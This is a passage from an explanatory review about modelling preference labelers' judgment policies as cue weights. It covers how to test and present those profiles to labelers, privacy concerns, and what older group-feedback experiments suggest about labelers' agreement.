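| Li and colleagues | Reddit communities | 84.9%; 83.7% without attributes | Named attributes without direction |
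| Barreto and colleagues | Individual weights | About 70% for simulated people | Unnamed features |

The accuracy figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. A regression on named cues is the best choice for showing labelers how they differ, even though it will usually predict less accurately than a reward model. Reward features could be a benchmark for how much the named cues miss.

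The goals of predicting new people's preferences and estimating each labeler's weights also call for different data. Barreto and colleagues prove an error bound for predicting the preferences of new people, and for a fixed number of labels the bound is lowest when every label comes from a different person. Policy capturing would be impossible with only one label per person. A developer with both goals could collect a few labels from most people and several hundred from some.

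*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) targets the causes of disagreement more directly. It learns a readable model of each labeler's safety judgments from their labels, in order to separate careless labeling from unclear instructions and differences in values. The paper acknowledges that the last two often overlap, because clarifying a vague rule usually means choosing between values.

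### What a fitted weight means

A weight describes which responses a person tends to choose, but not why. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's predicted win rate by 34 percentage points, probably because the responses that did so were off topic. When one user asked for outfit ideas for a formal event, a response urged them to rent or buy secondhand. Another user wanted help building a website and got advice about green web hosting. Dislike of environmentalism is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labelers described themselves as center or left-leaning.

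The weight still accurately summarizes those choices, but it would be a mistake to tell a labeler that they dislike sustainability, or to assume that the weight would stay the same for questions about recycling. *JudgeProfile* (2026) shows how much such associations can depend on the dataset. Picking the more verbose response matches the preferred answer 79% of the time in one dataset and 27% in another.

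Adding relevance to the cue list would help here, but an analyst can't list every alternative explanation. Edited pairs give stronger evidence. The rewriting technique from *PrefPalette* could produce two versions of an answer that differ only in how much they emphasize sustainability, both for prompts where the subject is relevant and for prompts where it isn't. If labelers reject the version with more emphasis only when the subject is irrelevant, relevance is the better explanation. The test depends on the rewrite changing nothing else, so someone has to check each pair for other differences.

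A second objection is that people may not weigh cues against each other at all. Ruth's weights of 2 for caution and 0.5 for detail fit this possibility fairly well. If responses differ by at most one unit on each cue, caution always outweighs detail, so she makes the same choices as someone who looks at caution first and uses detail only to break ties. No number of such pairs could distinguish the two policies. A pair in which one response is one unit more cautious and the other is five units more detailed could distinguish them. The weighted advantages are 2 for caution and 2.5 for detail, so a labeler who weighs the cues would usually choose the more detailed response, while one who looks at caution first would choose the more cautious one.

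The distinction hardly matters for predicting choices on ordinary pairs. It matters more if someone plans to negotiate over the weights, because a person who never trades caution for detail won't accept a compromise between them. An analyst should fit both rules and see which better predicts choices on reserved pairs with large conflicts.

Regression can also make a labeler who uses one cue appear to use several. Suppose a labeler rates responses on caution alone, and caution and detail correlate at 0.6. If caution is measured with a reliability of 0.8, an ordinary regression on the ratings will give detail about a fifth as much weight as caution, because detail helps predict the part of caution that the measure missed. Automated cues are often noisy, so a small weight on a cue that correlates with a dominant one is weak evidence that the labeler uses it.

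A model that passes these tests may still not describe how the person thinks. Findeis and colleagues warn that several constitutions may explain the same choices equally well, and that none can be assumed to reconstruct someone's true reasoning. The same is true of sets of weights. Labelers' written explanations offer some support for the automatically identified features. In Community Alignment, 60.4% of explanations mentioned something related to at least one of the four most active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. But the AI judge that matched explanations to features was told to ignore direction, so an explanation that praised sustainability would have matched a sustainability feature even if that feature lowered the response's chances of being chosen. The result shows that the features concern things people notice, but it doesn't show that the weights are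 right.

Analysts can still use fitted policies, but they are limited in what they can say. They can tell Ruth, "You usually chose the response with more warnings, even when the other was more detailed," because this describes her choices and she can check it. Telling her, "You care more about safety than about understanding," would go well beyond the data.

### Testing a policy before showing it

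An analyst can catch many problems with the following checks:

1. **Recover known weights.** Invent labelers with known weights, simulate their choices on the real pairs, and fit the model to those choices. If the estimates are far off, the pairs or the sample size need to change. This costs nothing and can happen before anyone labels anything.
2. **Compare with the group.** See whether Omar's fitted policy predicts his reserved choices better than the group's average policy does.
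3. **Swap the policies.** Ruth's policy should predict Ruth's choices better than Omar's policy does, and the reverse. Pairs on which the two policies make different predictions are the most useful for this.
4. **Compare with the repeats.** Repeat reliability limits accuracy as it limits R. If a labeler repeats 70% of their choices, and the two occasions are independent, no model can predict more than about 82% of them, so an accuracy of 78% would be excellent.
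5. **Edit the responses.** Change one cue in a few new pairs and check whether the labeler's choices shift as the weights predict.

A labeler's policy is most likely to fail the comparison with the group, because the group's policy is a good guess for most people and each person has few reserved pairs. If Omar's policy doesn't beat the group's, he may be typical, or he may not have judged enough informative pairs. The standard error of his weights helps distinguish these cases. A narrow range around the group mean suggests that he is typical, while a wide range means that he needs to judge more pairs before the analyst shows him anything.

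## Showing labelers the fitted policies

Once Ruth's and Omar's fitted policies have passed these checks, the analyst has to present them in a form that both labelers can read and dispute. Logistic weights are unsuitable because hardly anyone knows offhand what a weight of 2 means.

Sengupta and Te'eni (1993), in *Cognitive Feedback in GDSS*, describe what a group decision support system, or GDSS, can show people who make decisions together. In their example, a hiring panel rates applicants on work experience, test scores and education. The software can show each member the weights behind their own ratings, and it can show the panel how far its members agree and how consistently they decide as a group. A display for labelers needs similar contents:

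- each person's cue weights, with a range for each weight
- how often the person repeated their own choices, and how well the fitted policy predicted choices reserved for testing
- how similar two people's policies are
- pairs on which two policies predict opposite choices, and pairs on which a policy failed to predict its own labeler's choice

The example pairs are probably the most useful part, because a labeler can reread the responses and decide whether the explanation fits. But a few dramatic examples can make two labelers seem to disagree more than they do, so the display should also report how often their policies conflict.

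### A draft report for Ruth

Suppose Ruth and Omar each judged 200 pairs in which caution and detail varied independently, and later saw 20 of those pairs again. They also judged 40 reserved pairs. With the weights from the earlier example, Ruth's copy of the report might read:

> When two responses are equally detailed and one is a step more cautious, you choose the more cautious one about 88% of the time (the true figure is probably between 81% and 93%). When they are equally cautious and one is a step more detailed, you choose the more detailed one about 62% of the time (probably between 53% and 71%). You saw 20 pairs twice and made the same choice on 14 of them. This profile correctly predicted 31 of the 40 choices reserved for testing, so it misses part of how you choose. Omar gives more weight to detail and less to caution. Your two profiles predict the same choice on about 66% of pairs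 (probably between 58% and 73%), and you and Omar actually agreed on 118 of 200. Some of your disagreements probably arise because neither of you always repeats your own choices. On the question about sleeping tablets, you chose the response that only urges the user to see a doctor, and Omar chose the one that recommends a tablet and explains how it works, as your profiles predicted. On a question about sunburn, your profile predicted that you would choose the response with more warnings, but you chose the other one. What did the profile miss? This report describes which responses you chose, not why you chose them or which of you is right.

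A "step" is one standard deviation. The analyst should illustrate it with two real responses. The percentages in the first paragraph come from putting Ruth's weights of 2 and 0.5 into the logistic formula. The report gives the 66% calculated earlier instead of the policy similarity (G) because a correlation would mean little to most labelers.

### Turning weights into percentages

Many displays convert weights into shares that add up to 100%. One common method divides the square of each standardized weight by the sum of the squares. Weights of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 have squares of 0.16, 0.64 and 0.04, which add up to 0.84. The alternative is to divide each weight's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values, which is 1.4 in this example.

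| Weight | Share after squaring | Share of absolute weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 76% | 57% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 14% |

Squaring the weights makes the largest one look more dominant than it is. Two steps on a cue weighted 0.4 make up for one step on a cue weighted 0.8, yet their squared shares differ by a factor of four. Ruth's weights would become 94% caution and 6% detail instead of 80% and 20%, and Omar's would be the reverse. They would seem to have almost nothing in common, even though they could trade a warning for a longer explanation.

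The statistical reason for squaring is that, if the cues are uncorrelated, each squared weight is the share of variance in a person's ratings that the cue accounts for. This share is useful to an analyst, but a labeler who reads "76%" will probably take it as a measure of how much they care about the cue.

Shares of absolute weights are the better choice for labelers, but both methods drop the sign. A labeler who likes long responses looks the same as one who dislikes them, so the display has to show the direction separately. Both methods also make existing cues look less important when the analyst adds another.

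Correlated cues cause a further problem for methods that count only the variance unique to each cue. If two cues have equal weights and correlate at 0.9, only 10% of the variance that the policy predicts is unique to one cue or the other. Rescaling the unique parts to 100% would give a 50/50 split and hide how little the data can separate the cues.

### Trying out different weights

Hammond and Brehmer's POLICY (1973) was an interactive computer program based on cognitive feedback. People in a dispute could use it to express their judgment policies, compare them, change them, and see how the changes would affect the conflict.

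A modern version could do this for Ruth and Omar with the earlier formulas. With their current weights, they should agree on about 59% of pairs. If Omar alone gave caution and detail equal weight, and both labelers stayed equally consistent, agreement would rise to about 66%. If Ruth did so too, it would reach roughly 70%. Before negotiating, they could see that a compromise by one of them would bring most of the possible gain, and that no change in weights would remove the disagreements caused by inconsistency.

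The forecast is optimistic because the weights people enter on a screen are only intentions, and they may apply new weights less consistently, as participants did in Brehmer's experiments. An analyst should therefore refit both labelers' policies using new pairs that they judge after changing their weights.

### Recognizing one's own policy

Labelers can usefully contest a profile only if they know something about how they judge. People describe their own weights poorly, as earlier sections explained, but they are better at recognizing them.

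The best-known evidence comes from two experiments by Reilly and Doherty, which *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2007) describes and criticizes. In the 1989 experiment, 11 students each judged 160 cases with 19 cues, then tried to pick their own fitted policy out of a set that included other students'. Seven succeeded, which Reilly and Doherty called "an astonishing degree of insight." In the 1992 experiment, students judged 100 cases with either 6 or 12 cues, and 35 of 77 (45%) identified their own policy.

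The format may have helped the students find their own policies. Reilly and Doherty presented each policy as a set of numbers adding up to 100, which they calculated from squared correlations. They entered a zero for any cue whose effect was not statistically significant at the 1% level, and most students said they had used the zeros to find their policy. A student who remembered ignoring one cue could look for a policy with a zero for that cue, without knowing how they had weighed the others.

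The number of zeros a student got also depended on how predictable their judgments were. Beckstead calculates that the 1989 test could reliably detect a cue accounting for 0.8% of the variance in judgments if the other cues explained 90% of it. If they explained only 50%, the cue had to account for 3.9%. Less predictable students could therefore get more zeros even if they used just as many cues.

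A display for labelers shouldn't show uncertain weights as zero either, because a nonsignificant weight doesn't justify telling someone that they don't use a cue. In one of Beckstead's examples, a regression on 30 cases gave a cue a weight of 0.267 with a standard error of 0.146, which is not significant at the 5% level. The 95% range runs from about −0.04 to 0.57, so the person might ignore the cue or rely on it twice as much as the estimate suggests. If the true weight were 0.267, the test would miss the effect 58% of the time.

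*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000) tested whether 32 British family doctors could recognize their own policies about ten months after making prescribing decisions for hypothetical patients. Each doctor saw bar charts of 12 fitted policies and ranked the three that seemed closest to their own. About 48% included the right one, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The doctors were no better at recognizing the weights they had stated. This is decent evidence of some lasting self-knowledge, but the charts marked significant cues with darker bars, which may have given the same kind of clue as the zeros.

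In a second experiment, 30 doctors chose which information to look at before deciding. Their choices resembled their ratings of how much each item influenced them, but not the weights fitted to their decisions. People may therefore know what they pay attention to better than they know what influences their decisions. Ruth could be right that she reads every explanation carefully, even if explanations rarely determine her choice.

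A person's stated and fitted weights can differ even when the person understands their own policy. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that studies of self-insight compare two estimates of a person's policy, one inferred from their judgments and one obtained by asking them. Either estimate could be wrong. Dhami and Mumpower report Hammond's view that clinical judgment is hard to communicate because people learn to substitute one cue for another. If Ruth accepts either an explicit warning or advice to see a pharmacist, she might truthfully call both important while a regression gives each a moderate weight.

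### Letting labelers confirm or contest a profile

Asking "Is this you?" is a weak test, because many people would accept a profile that says they value accuracy and clear explanations. A better test is to show each labeler their own profile mixed with four invented ones in the same format and ask which is theirs. If 40 labelers tried this, about eight would pick correctly by guessing. A result near eight would mean that the profiles are wrong or that labelers can't recognize them. Either way, a labeler's approval would be little evidence that their profile is accurate.

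When a labeler objects to their profile, the analyst should test the objection with new comparisons. If Ruth says that length doesn't matter to her, the analyst can give her pairs that differ only in length. If she keeps choosing the longer response, the profile is probably right about her choices. She may still not want length to count, so the analyst should record her objection alongside the fitted weight.

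### Personal models in a food charity

In 2019, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, reported the closest precedent for this kind of display. They spent a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that matches surplus food with organizations that can use it. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but recipients in poorer areas may be farther away. The researchers recruited 23 donors, recipients, volunteers and staff to help design an algorithm that balanced these goals:

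1. Each participant chose between two possible recipients in 40–50 randomly generated pairs. The cues included travel time, poverty rate and recent donations. The researchers fitted a linear model to each person's choices.
2. Participants who wanted to elaborate on their views wrote a scoring rule by assigning points to each cue. Thirteen people then judged another 50–100 pairs to update their fitted model.
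3. Participants judged 50 new pairs, then saw graphs of their fitted model and their written rule without learning which was which. A researcher went through every pair on which the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's choice.
4. Participants picked the model that better represented their beliefs.

Of the 15 people who reached the last step, 10 picked the fitted model and five picked their written rule. For the 14 with complete results, the fitted models correctly predicted an average of 83% of the new choices, and the written rules 78%. People had already seen how well each model predicted their choices, and for many the fitted model was also the more recent one, so the comparison does not cleanly test whether people recognized their own policies. It does show that people with no programming background could inspect a fitted model and reject it.

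Their reasons also show why a labeler might reject an accurate profile. One representative of a recipient organization chose the rule he had written over the fitted model, although his rule predicted only 76% of his choices and the model predicted 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles and distrusted his case-by-case answers. A staff member had written a rule that favored poorer recipients, but she gave more weight to travel time when choosing between pairs. She picked the fitted model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. A volunteer realized while writing a rule that she had sometimes favored large organizations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size shouldn't matter.

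Lee and colleagues then had the personal models vote on where each donation should go, using a weighted Borda count. In a simulation of 1,760 past donations, the combined algorithm chose recipients in areas with a median poverty rate of 21.6%, compared with 18.3% for the staff's actual decisions, and did not increase the distance traveled. However, the algorithm included the models of eight people who had left the study before they could inspect their models. A developer who wants labelers' approval should not count people as having approved models they had no chance to inspect.

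*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) proposes a similar system for public deliberation. The system would learn an explicit model of each participant and use a language model only to elicit their priorities. Participants could check whether the system had correctly learned their priorities, the importance of each one, and where they felt conflicted or indifferent. This check would be useful for labelers too, because a weight near zero can hide a strong conflict between reasons. The paper is theoretical and does not test the proposal on people.

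### Showing people each other's profiles

A private profile can help a labeler check the analysis, but Ruth cannot learn how she differs from Omar without seeing something about him. At a workshop, Lee and colleagues gave five participants a handout of individual models and group averages. They later showed participants their own model beside the average for each stakeholder group.

Most reactions were favorable. Eight people found it reassuring that others shared their guiding principles, such as favoring areas with more poverty. People disagreed mainly about how to balance the factors, so a display showing only the direction of each weight would have hidden the disagreement. A staff member who had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about travel time found that many gave it less weight than she expected. Employees also discovered that they disagreed with one another about the size of recipient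 organizations.

One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to food access, income and poverty, because she inferred that they believed in different principles. She may have been wrong about at least one of them, since the staff member whose choices emphasized travel time had written a rule favoring poorer recipients. Shared profiles should therefore come with each person's reasons, or at least a warning that the weights don't show them.

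Seeing other people's weights may also create pressure to conform. Nearly all of Lee and colleagues' participants gave the charity's staff the most voting power because the staff knew the operation best. If labelers defer to a supervisor in the same way, they might treat the supervisor's profile as the correct answer. A group average could have a similar effect, even without names.

Showing profiles only after a discussion would avoid this pressure at first, but labelers might never discuss their real differences. Sengupta and Te'eni cite research suggesting that groups overestimate how much they agree and spend most of their time on information they already share. It makes sense to collect all the original labels first, let labelers check their own profiles in private, and then start the discussion with anonymous examples from several profiles. Names can be revealed later if everyone consents.

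Sengupta and Te'eni also describe a way to distinguish public conformity from real acceptance, which is to remove the group's influence and see whether the person's behavior reverts. For labelers, this means judging new pairs in private after the discussion. If Omar argues for more warnings in the meeting but privately chooses as he did before, the group has changed what he says without changing his judgment policy. The analyst should also mark all labels made after labelers have seen a profile, since the labelers may be trying to live up to it.

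Seeing each other's weights could also help labelers misreport their preferences strategically. Lee and colleagues think this is unlikely to work because each person's model affects many unpredictable decisions. That argument is weaker for a broad cue such as caution, because Ruth could always choose the more cautious response without predicting where her labels would matter. The researchers acknowledge that the question needs testing in real use.

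### Mistaking noise for values

Even honest labelers can argue over a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose Ruth and Omar had identical weights on ten unrelated cues, made 67 comparisons each, and saw only the largest gap between their separately estimated weights. At least half the time, that gap would exceed 0.63, which is larger than the typical real difference of 0.59 on prose versus lists.

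The analyst should confirm any highlighted difference on new pairs before describing it as a disagreement. If the evidence is still unclear, the analyst can write, "There isn't enough information to tell whether you and Omar differ on warmth." Leaving warmth out of the report could suggest that they agree on it. The analyst shouldn't give a difference a name such as "safety-minded" or "permissive," because people may defend the label even after better data show it was wrong.

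### Keeping profiles private

A profile can reveal more about a labeler than any single choice does. The weight a labeler gives to religious tradition or political balance may be good evidence of their beliefs, and European Union data protection law gives extra protection to information that reveals religious beliefs or political opinions. A developer could also use profiles to stop giving work to labelers whose values it finds inconvenient. Labelers should know before they start whether anyone will build a profile of them, who will see it, and whether refusing to be profiled will affect their pay or future work.

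Removing names gives little privacy in a small team. If only Ruth and Omar took part, each would recognize the other's profile. Showing only the average of their weights would not help, because Ruth could double it and subtract her own weights to get Omar's. In a team of three, she could calculate the average of the other two people's weights. Averages can expose people even in large groups if the developer updates them whenever someone leaves. If a group of 20 loses one member, anyone who has both averages can multiply the old one by 20 and subtract 19 times the new one to get the departed member's exact weights.

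Developers can reduce these risks by setting a minimum group size, updating averages only after several people have joined or left, and using invented profiles as examples. They can also keep individual profiles from supervisors and delete them when the project ends. But the analyst needs labeler IDs to fit the policies, so anyone with access to the IDs and the original choices could rebuild a deleted profile. If the developer wants to keep the labels for training after the study, it should store the IDs separately and restrict who can link them to the labels.

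## Does the feedback bring people into agreement?

Showing labelers each other's profiles carries the privacy risks and pressure to conform described above, so a developer should know whether it increases agreement. Feedback could make people's weights more similar (policy similarity, or G) or make each person more consistent (cognitive control, or R). Agreement on actual cases (r) depends on both. The best experiment found a clear effect on consistency and an uncertain effect on weights. Other experiments found more agreement on cases, but several of them also used a facilitator or a fixed procedure, which could explain the result.

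### Thirty groups rating job applicants

Sengupta and Te'eni tested the hiring software described earlier on 90 information systems students in 30 groups of three. Only half the groups received cognitive feedback. The students rated applicants from 1 to 9 based on work experience, test scores and education.

The researchers first had to create disagreement within each group. Each student rated 60 applicants and, after each rating, saw the rating given by an invented committee of experts. Members of the same group learned from committees that weighted the cues differently. For example, one committee gave work experience a weight of 0.8 and the other two cues 0.1 each, while another gave education 0.8. After 10–20 minutes of this training, ratings within a group correlated at only about 0.39.

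The groups then went through four blocks of ten new applicants. In each block:

1. Each student rated the ten applicants alone.
2. Students could look at the other two members' ratings and revise their own as often as they liked.
3. The three students met at one computer and agreed on a rating for each applicant.

Students in the feedback groups also saw a bar chart of everyone's weights, each person's cognitive control, and how similar each pair's policies were. They saw the rating predicted by a person's fitted policy beside each rating the person gave.

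The table shows the average results, based on each student's final individual ratings. Sengupta and Te'eni don't report agreement on cases separately for the two conditions, so the last two columns show an estimate, G × R². This estimate leaves out the equation's residual term and treats every pair as average.

| Block | R, feedback | R, no feedback | G, feedback | G, no feedback | Estimated r, feedback | Estimated r, no feedback |
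|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

Feedback had a large and statistically significant effect on cognitive control. Without it, students became less consistent in the second block, as in Brehmer's experiments, and their estimated agreement fell from 0.44 to 0.36 even though they had come to weigh the cues more similarly. Their consistency then gradually recovered. The feedback groups had no such dip.

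Weights converged in both conditions, and the difference between the conditions was not significant (p = 0.21). This is only weak evidence that feedback has no effect on weights. The published test statistic implies that the true average difference in G could plausibly be from −0.03 to +0.14. With 15 groups in each condition, an experiment would detect an effect of half a standard deviation only about one time in four.

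The comparison was also demanding, because the groups without feedback saw each other's ratings and had to discuss every applicant. By the last block their G was already 0.91, which left little room for feedback to raise it. The experiment therefore tests whether seeing weights adds anything to seeing ratings and discussing the applicants. That is the right comparison for a developer who could hold a meeting instead of building profiles.

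In the last block, the feedback groups' estimated agreement was 0.18 higher. About four-fifths of this gap comes from better cognitive control and a fifth from more similar weights. If the estimate is roughly right, feedback helped these students agree mainly by helping each apply a policy reliably.

### Consistency on screen

Some of that reliability may have come from copying. The display showed each student the ratings that their own fitted policy predicted. A student who typed in those numbers instead of making new judgments would have reached an R close to 1 without learning to judge more consistently. Students with feedback also had more time to copy, since they averaged 3.5 rounds of rating per block at 176 seconds each, or about ten minutes, compared with about four minutes for the others.

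The figures for G have a similar weakness. Students could see each other's ratings of the same ten applicants before finalizing their own, so they could move toward each other's numbers without adopting each other's weights. Lower consistency also makes fitted weights noisier, which tends to make two people's policies look less alike than they are. Part of the feedback groups' small advantage in G might therefore result from their advantage in R.

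Fitting three weights to ten ratings exaggerates cognitive control in both conditions, and low values more than high ones, since even random ratings would produce an average R² of about a third. A standard correction lowers 0.92 to about 0.88 and 0.70 to about 0.48, so the real gap may have been wider than the table shows.

The best check would be to have people judge new cases after the display is gone. Each student rated ten more applicants at the end, and Sengupta and Te'eni used these ratings to measure how far each member's policy was from the group's. The distance was smaller in groups that had settled on an explicit joint strategy. The researchers don't report whether students who had received feedback were still more consistent in these last ratings, so the improvement may have ended when the display was removed.

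Feedback did change how the groups worked. Groups with feedback were significantly more likely to agree on weights first and derive the ratings from them, whereas the others more often agreed on ratings without discussing weights. Twelve of the 15 groups with feedback formed an explicit joint strategy, compared with seven of the 15 groups without it. The paper reports this as support for its hypothesis, with p = 0.058. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives about 0.13.

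### Private and shared feedback

Sengupta and Te'eni gave students their own profile and their colleagues' profiles together, so their experiment can't show which of the two mattered. Harmon and Rohrbaugh compared the two kinds of feedback in 1990. According to a 2008 review of research on cognitive conflict, their groups had three to six people who already weighed the cues differently, so no training was necessary. In some groups everyone saw everyone's feedback, in others each person saw only their own, and in the rest no one received any. Each group then agreed on a common judgment policy, and each member judged cases alone.

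Private feedback made no detectable difference, so the researchers combined the groups that received it with the groups that had no feedback. Members who had seen everyone's feedback agreed with each other more than members of the combined groups did, but their groups' joint judgments were no more accurate.

This makes sense, because Ruth can't move toward Omar's way of judging if she knows only her own. Developers probably shouldn't expect private profiles to increase agreement, although the profiles are still useful for catching errors in the analysis. The evidence that private feedback doesn't increase agreement is weaker than the evidence that sharing does, because a modest effect of private feedback could easily have gone undetected. It is also unclear whether sharing made people's weights more similar or made each person more consistent.

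Members who had seen everyone's feedback did not support their group's policy more strongly than the others did, and they were no more satisfied with the method. This is a reason for labeling projects to ask people whether they accept a joint policy, even if their labels now match.

Seeing another person's weights doesn't guarantee understanding that person's policy, either. In 1984 Dhir and Markman gave a married couple feedback on both their judgment policies. Afterward the husband was better at predicting his wife's policy, but the wife was worse at predicting her husband's. One couple can't show how common this is, but a labeling project could easily test for it by asking Ruth to predict Omar's next few choices.

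### Feedback, structure and leadership

Many of the procedures that include cognitive feedback also include a good deal of help from other people. Reagan-Cirincione (1994), in *Improving the Accuracy of Group Judgment*, lays out an unusually thorough one with 11 steps:

| Steps | Who | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Each person | States weights, judges 25 cases, sees the fitted weights, and reconciles the two |
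| 4–5 | Group | Sees everyone's reconciled weights and discusses them with a facilitator |
| 6–8 | Group | Sets joint weights, judges 25 cases, sees the fitted weights, and discusses them |
| 9–11 | Group | Revises the weights, judges 25 cases, sees the results, and agrees on a final policy |

A facilitator led every group stage, and a computer analyst assisted. If the groups did well, the reason could be the displays, the facilitator, the discussion or the practice. The procedure also can't show whether feedback produces agreement, because its last step is a discussion that continues until the group reaches consensus.

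In step 6, the group judged each case before seeing what its own weights predicted, but in step 9 it saw the prediction first. A group that sees the prediction first can simply accept it, so high consistency in step 9 would be hard to interpret, for the same reason as in Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment. An analyst who wants to measure labelers' consistency should hide the predictions until after they choose.

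Harmon tried to separate some of these influences in 1998. Groups of three to five people who already differed used either a conventional method or policy modeling, in which they worked out an explicit judgment policy together. Some groups met face to face and others spoke over an audio link. Policy modeling led to more agreement because it structured the discussion, not because of the computer-generated feedback. The audio link did not affect agreement, though people found it more satisfying.

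If the same is true of labelers, a developer could get much of the benefit from a good agenda, for example by asking a group to settle how much a warning should count before discussing individual responses. This would require no fitted weights and avoid most of the privacy problems. But labelers would be working from their own descriptions of how they judge, which are often inaccurate.

Leadership is another possible explanation. Hiltz, Johnson and Turoff (1991), in *Group Decision Support*, had 24 groups of five professionals and managers agree on a ranking through computer conferences. Some groups used software to elect a discussion leader, some periodically saw tables of each item's average rank and how much the group agreed on it, and others had both or neither. Having a leader increased consensus and had a larger effect than the tables.

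The tables in that experiment showed where a group disagreed but not how its members weighed different factors, so it didn't test judgment profiles. Its design is still the right one for separating the effect of feedback from that of leadership. With 24 groups divided among four conditions, though, it could detect only fairly large effects.

Bose and Paradice's 1999 experiment studied cognitive feedback combined with a formal method for scoring options on several criteria, so its result isn't clear evidence for feedback alone. It compared groups of three that used no software, a simple support system or a more advanced one. The simple system made no difference. Groups with the advanced system agreed more and were more consistent than groups with the simple one.

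Adding a mediator doesn't always help. In 1983 Holzworth introduced mediators partway through an experiment with people who had learned to weight information differently. The mediators had no effect on agreement, policy similarity or joint judgments. Agreement rose over time anyway, but policy similarity and consistency did not increase measurably.

Several changes that are each too small to detect can together produce this result, even though it looks impossible under the two-person equation. If G rises from 0.80 to 0.84 and each person's R rises from 0.80 to 0.83, r rises from 0.51 to 0.58. The pairs might also have come to share a habit that the fitted policies did not capture. Studies of labelers should therefore report estimates and their uncertainty for all three outcomes, instead of treating a nonsignificant change as no change.

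Training people to communicate seems more promising than adding a mediator. Alexander (1979) taught some pairs a technique called region of validity, in which each person looks for conditions that would make the other's position correct. Trained pairs reduced their disagreement more than untrained pairs did, but understood each other no better. Ruth and Omar might also learn to reduce their disagreement without either learning how the other judges.

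### How much people converge on their own

Feedback has to produce more agreement than people would reach without it. The most relevant baseline is McCarthy's 1977 experiment because, as in preference labeling, participants already differed in how they judged and nobody told them a correct answer. They could discuss the cases but didn't have to reach a joint judgment.

Participants assumed at the start that they judged alike. Early on, consistency affected their agreement more than policy similarity did, and later the two mattered about equally. Agreement, policy similarity and consistency all increased as participants worked through the cases, even though they were not shown any weights. A project that introduced profiles and then saw labelers converge would therefore need a comparison group to tell whether the profiles were responsible.

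Some disagreements have little to do with weights. Summers, Ashworth and Feldman-Summers (1977) collected judgments about solutions to societal problems and paired people's answers at random, without letting them talk. People's judgment policies were quite similar, and their inconsistency was the main limit on agreement. Such a group would benefit from feedback that improved consistency but would gain little from negotiating over the weights.

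The choice of cases can also make the feedback seem to have worked. Brehmer found in 1975 that pairs agreed more when the cues were correlated, even though they had done less to reduce the differences between their policies. A developer who tested Ruth and Omar only on ordinary responses could likewise see them agree more when they had hardly changed how they judged.

### Why there are so few experiments

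The 2008 review found 126 works published after 1976 that cited Hammond's 1965 paper or Brehmer's 1976 review. Only 17 of them studied cognitive conflict with the lens model. Eight of the 17 had appeared by 1979, and no later year had more than one.

Fewer still are relevant to labelers. Three of the 17 studies compared the effects of psychiatric drugs on people's ability to resolve conflicts or learn from each other. In seven, the participants never interacted at the stage where the conflict was supposed to occur. Only five involved groups of three or more: those by Harmon and Rohrbaugh; Sengupta and Te'eni; Reagan-Cirincione; Harmon; and Bose and Paradice. The search would have missed research that cited neither paper, including some work on negotiation, but it is unlikely to have missed a large body of experiments in Hammond's own tradition.

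Joseph McGrath, whose 1984 book introduced many group researchers to this approach, was unenthusiastic. He called the work limited, noted that most of it had studied only pairs, and described the method as "very elaborate." He also concluded from a 1979 study by Rohrbaugh, which compared social judgment analysis with the Delphi technique, that cognitive feedback was not very effective at improving group judgment. (In a Delphi study, people revise their estimates over several rounds after seeing a summary of everyone's answers.)

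Researchers in the tradition gave their own reasons at a 2006 meeting of the Brunswik Society. Some had felt that Hammond and Brehmer had already answered the interesting questions and other topics were more appealing. The experiments also needed many participants and a lot of time, and later students often lacked the statistical training.

None of these reasons shows that feedback fails. Two of them matter less now, because software can fit the policies and labeling projects already collect thousands of judgments from paid participants. But because there are few studies, most results described here come from one experiment that nobody has repeated.

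From the mid-1990s, many group researchers began to measure conflict differently, using short questionnaires that asked, for instance, how often people in a work unit disagreed about their work. The answers show whether people feel that they disagree, but not whether they disagree because their weights differ or because they judge inconsistently. This larger literature therefore does little to help predict what effect profiles would have.

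### From trained weights to real preferences

As of December 2026, no published trial appears to have shown preference labelers their fitted judgment policies. The food charity study comes closest, but it didn't test whether seeing the models made people agree. Any prediction about labelers therefore depends on how well the results of the older experiments apply to them.

The biggest difference is where the weights come from. Hammond wanted to show that conflict could arise from thinking alone, so his theory set motives and values aside. A student in Sengupta and Te'eni's experiment believed that work experience mattered most because an invented committee had rated applicants that way for 20 minutes or less. If two colleagues seemed to rely on test scores and education, the student had nothing personal at stake and could reasonably assume that they had also learned something true, and move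 toward equal weights.

Omar's preference for detail is different, because learning that Ruth cares more about warnings gives him no reason to think he is wrong about what he prefers. Her reasons might still persuade him. How far this difference limits the comparison with the students depends on the labelers' role. If Omar and Ruth are both guessing what the developer wants, her choices are evidence of what that is, and converging makes as much sense as it did for the students. If they represent different parts of the public, they may have no reason to converge.

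Participants in the studies by McCarthy, Harmon and Rohrbaugh, and Harmon used their own weights instead of artificial ones, so these results are better evidence about labelers. They are also fairly encouraging about agreement. But Harmon and Rohrbaugh could score their participants' accuracy, so the task had a correct answer that everyone was trying to find. McCarthy's participants had no correct answer to learn from, but they also received no cognitive feedback. Experiments have largely not tested the combination that matters most for preference labels, which is real differences in values, shared profiles and no correct answer.

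Stakes could also change the result. In *Cognitive conflict and goal conflict effects on task performance* (1977), people made worse predictions when they competed for payoffs than when they didn't. The experiment measured prediction error and participants never discussed the cases, so it doesn't show that competition prevents agreement. But results from cooperative students may not hold when people can gain at another's expense, as labelers might if the developer's decision about caution affects their own community. If labelers' pay instead depends on matching each other, they could change their choices after seeing the profiles without changing their minds.

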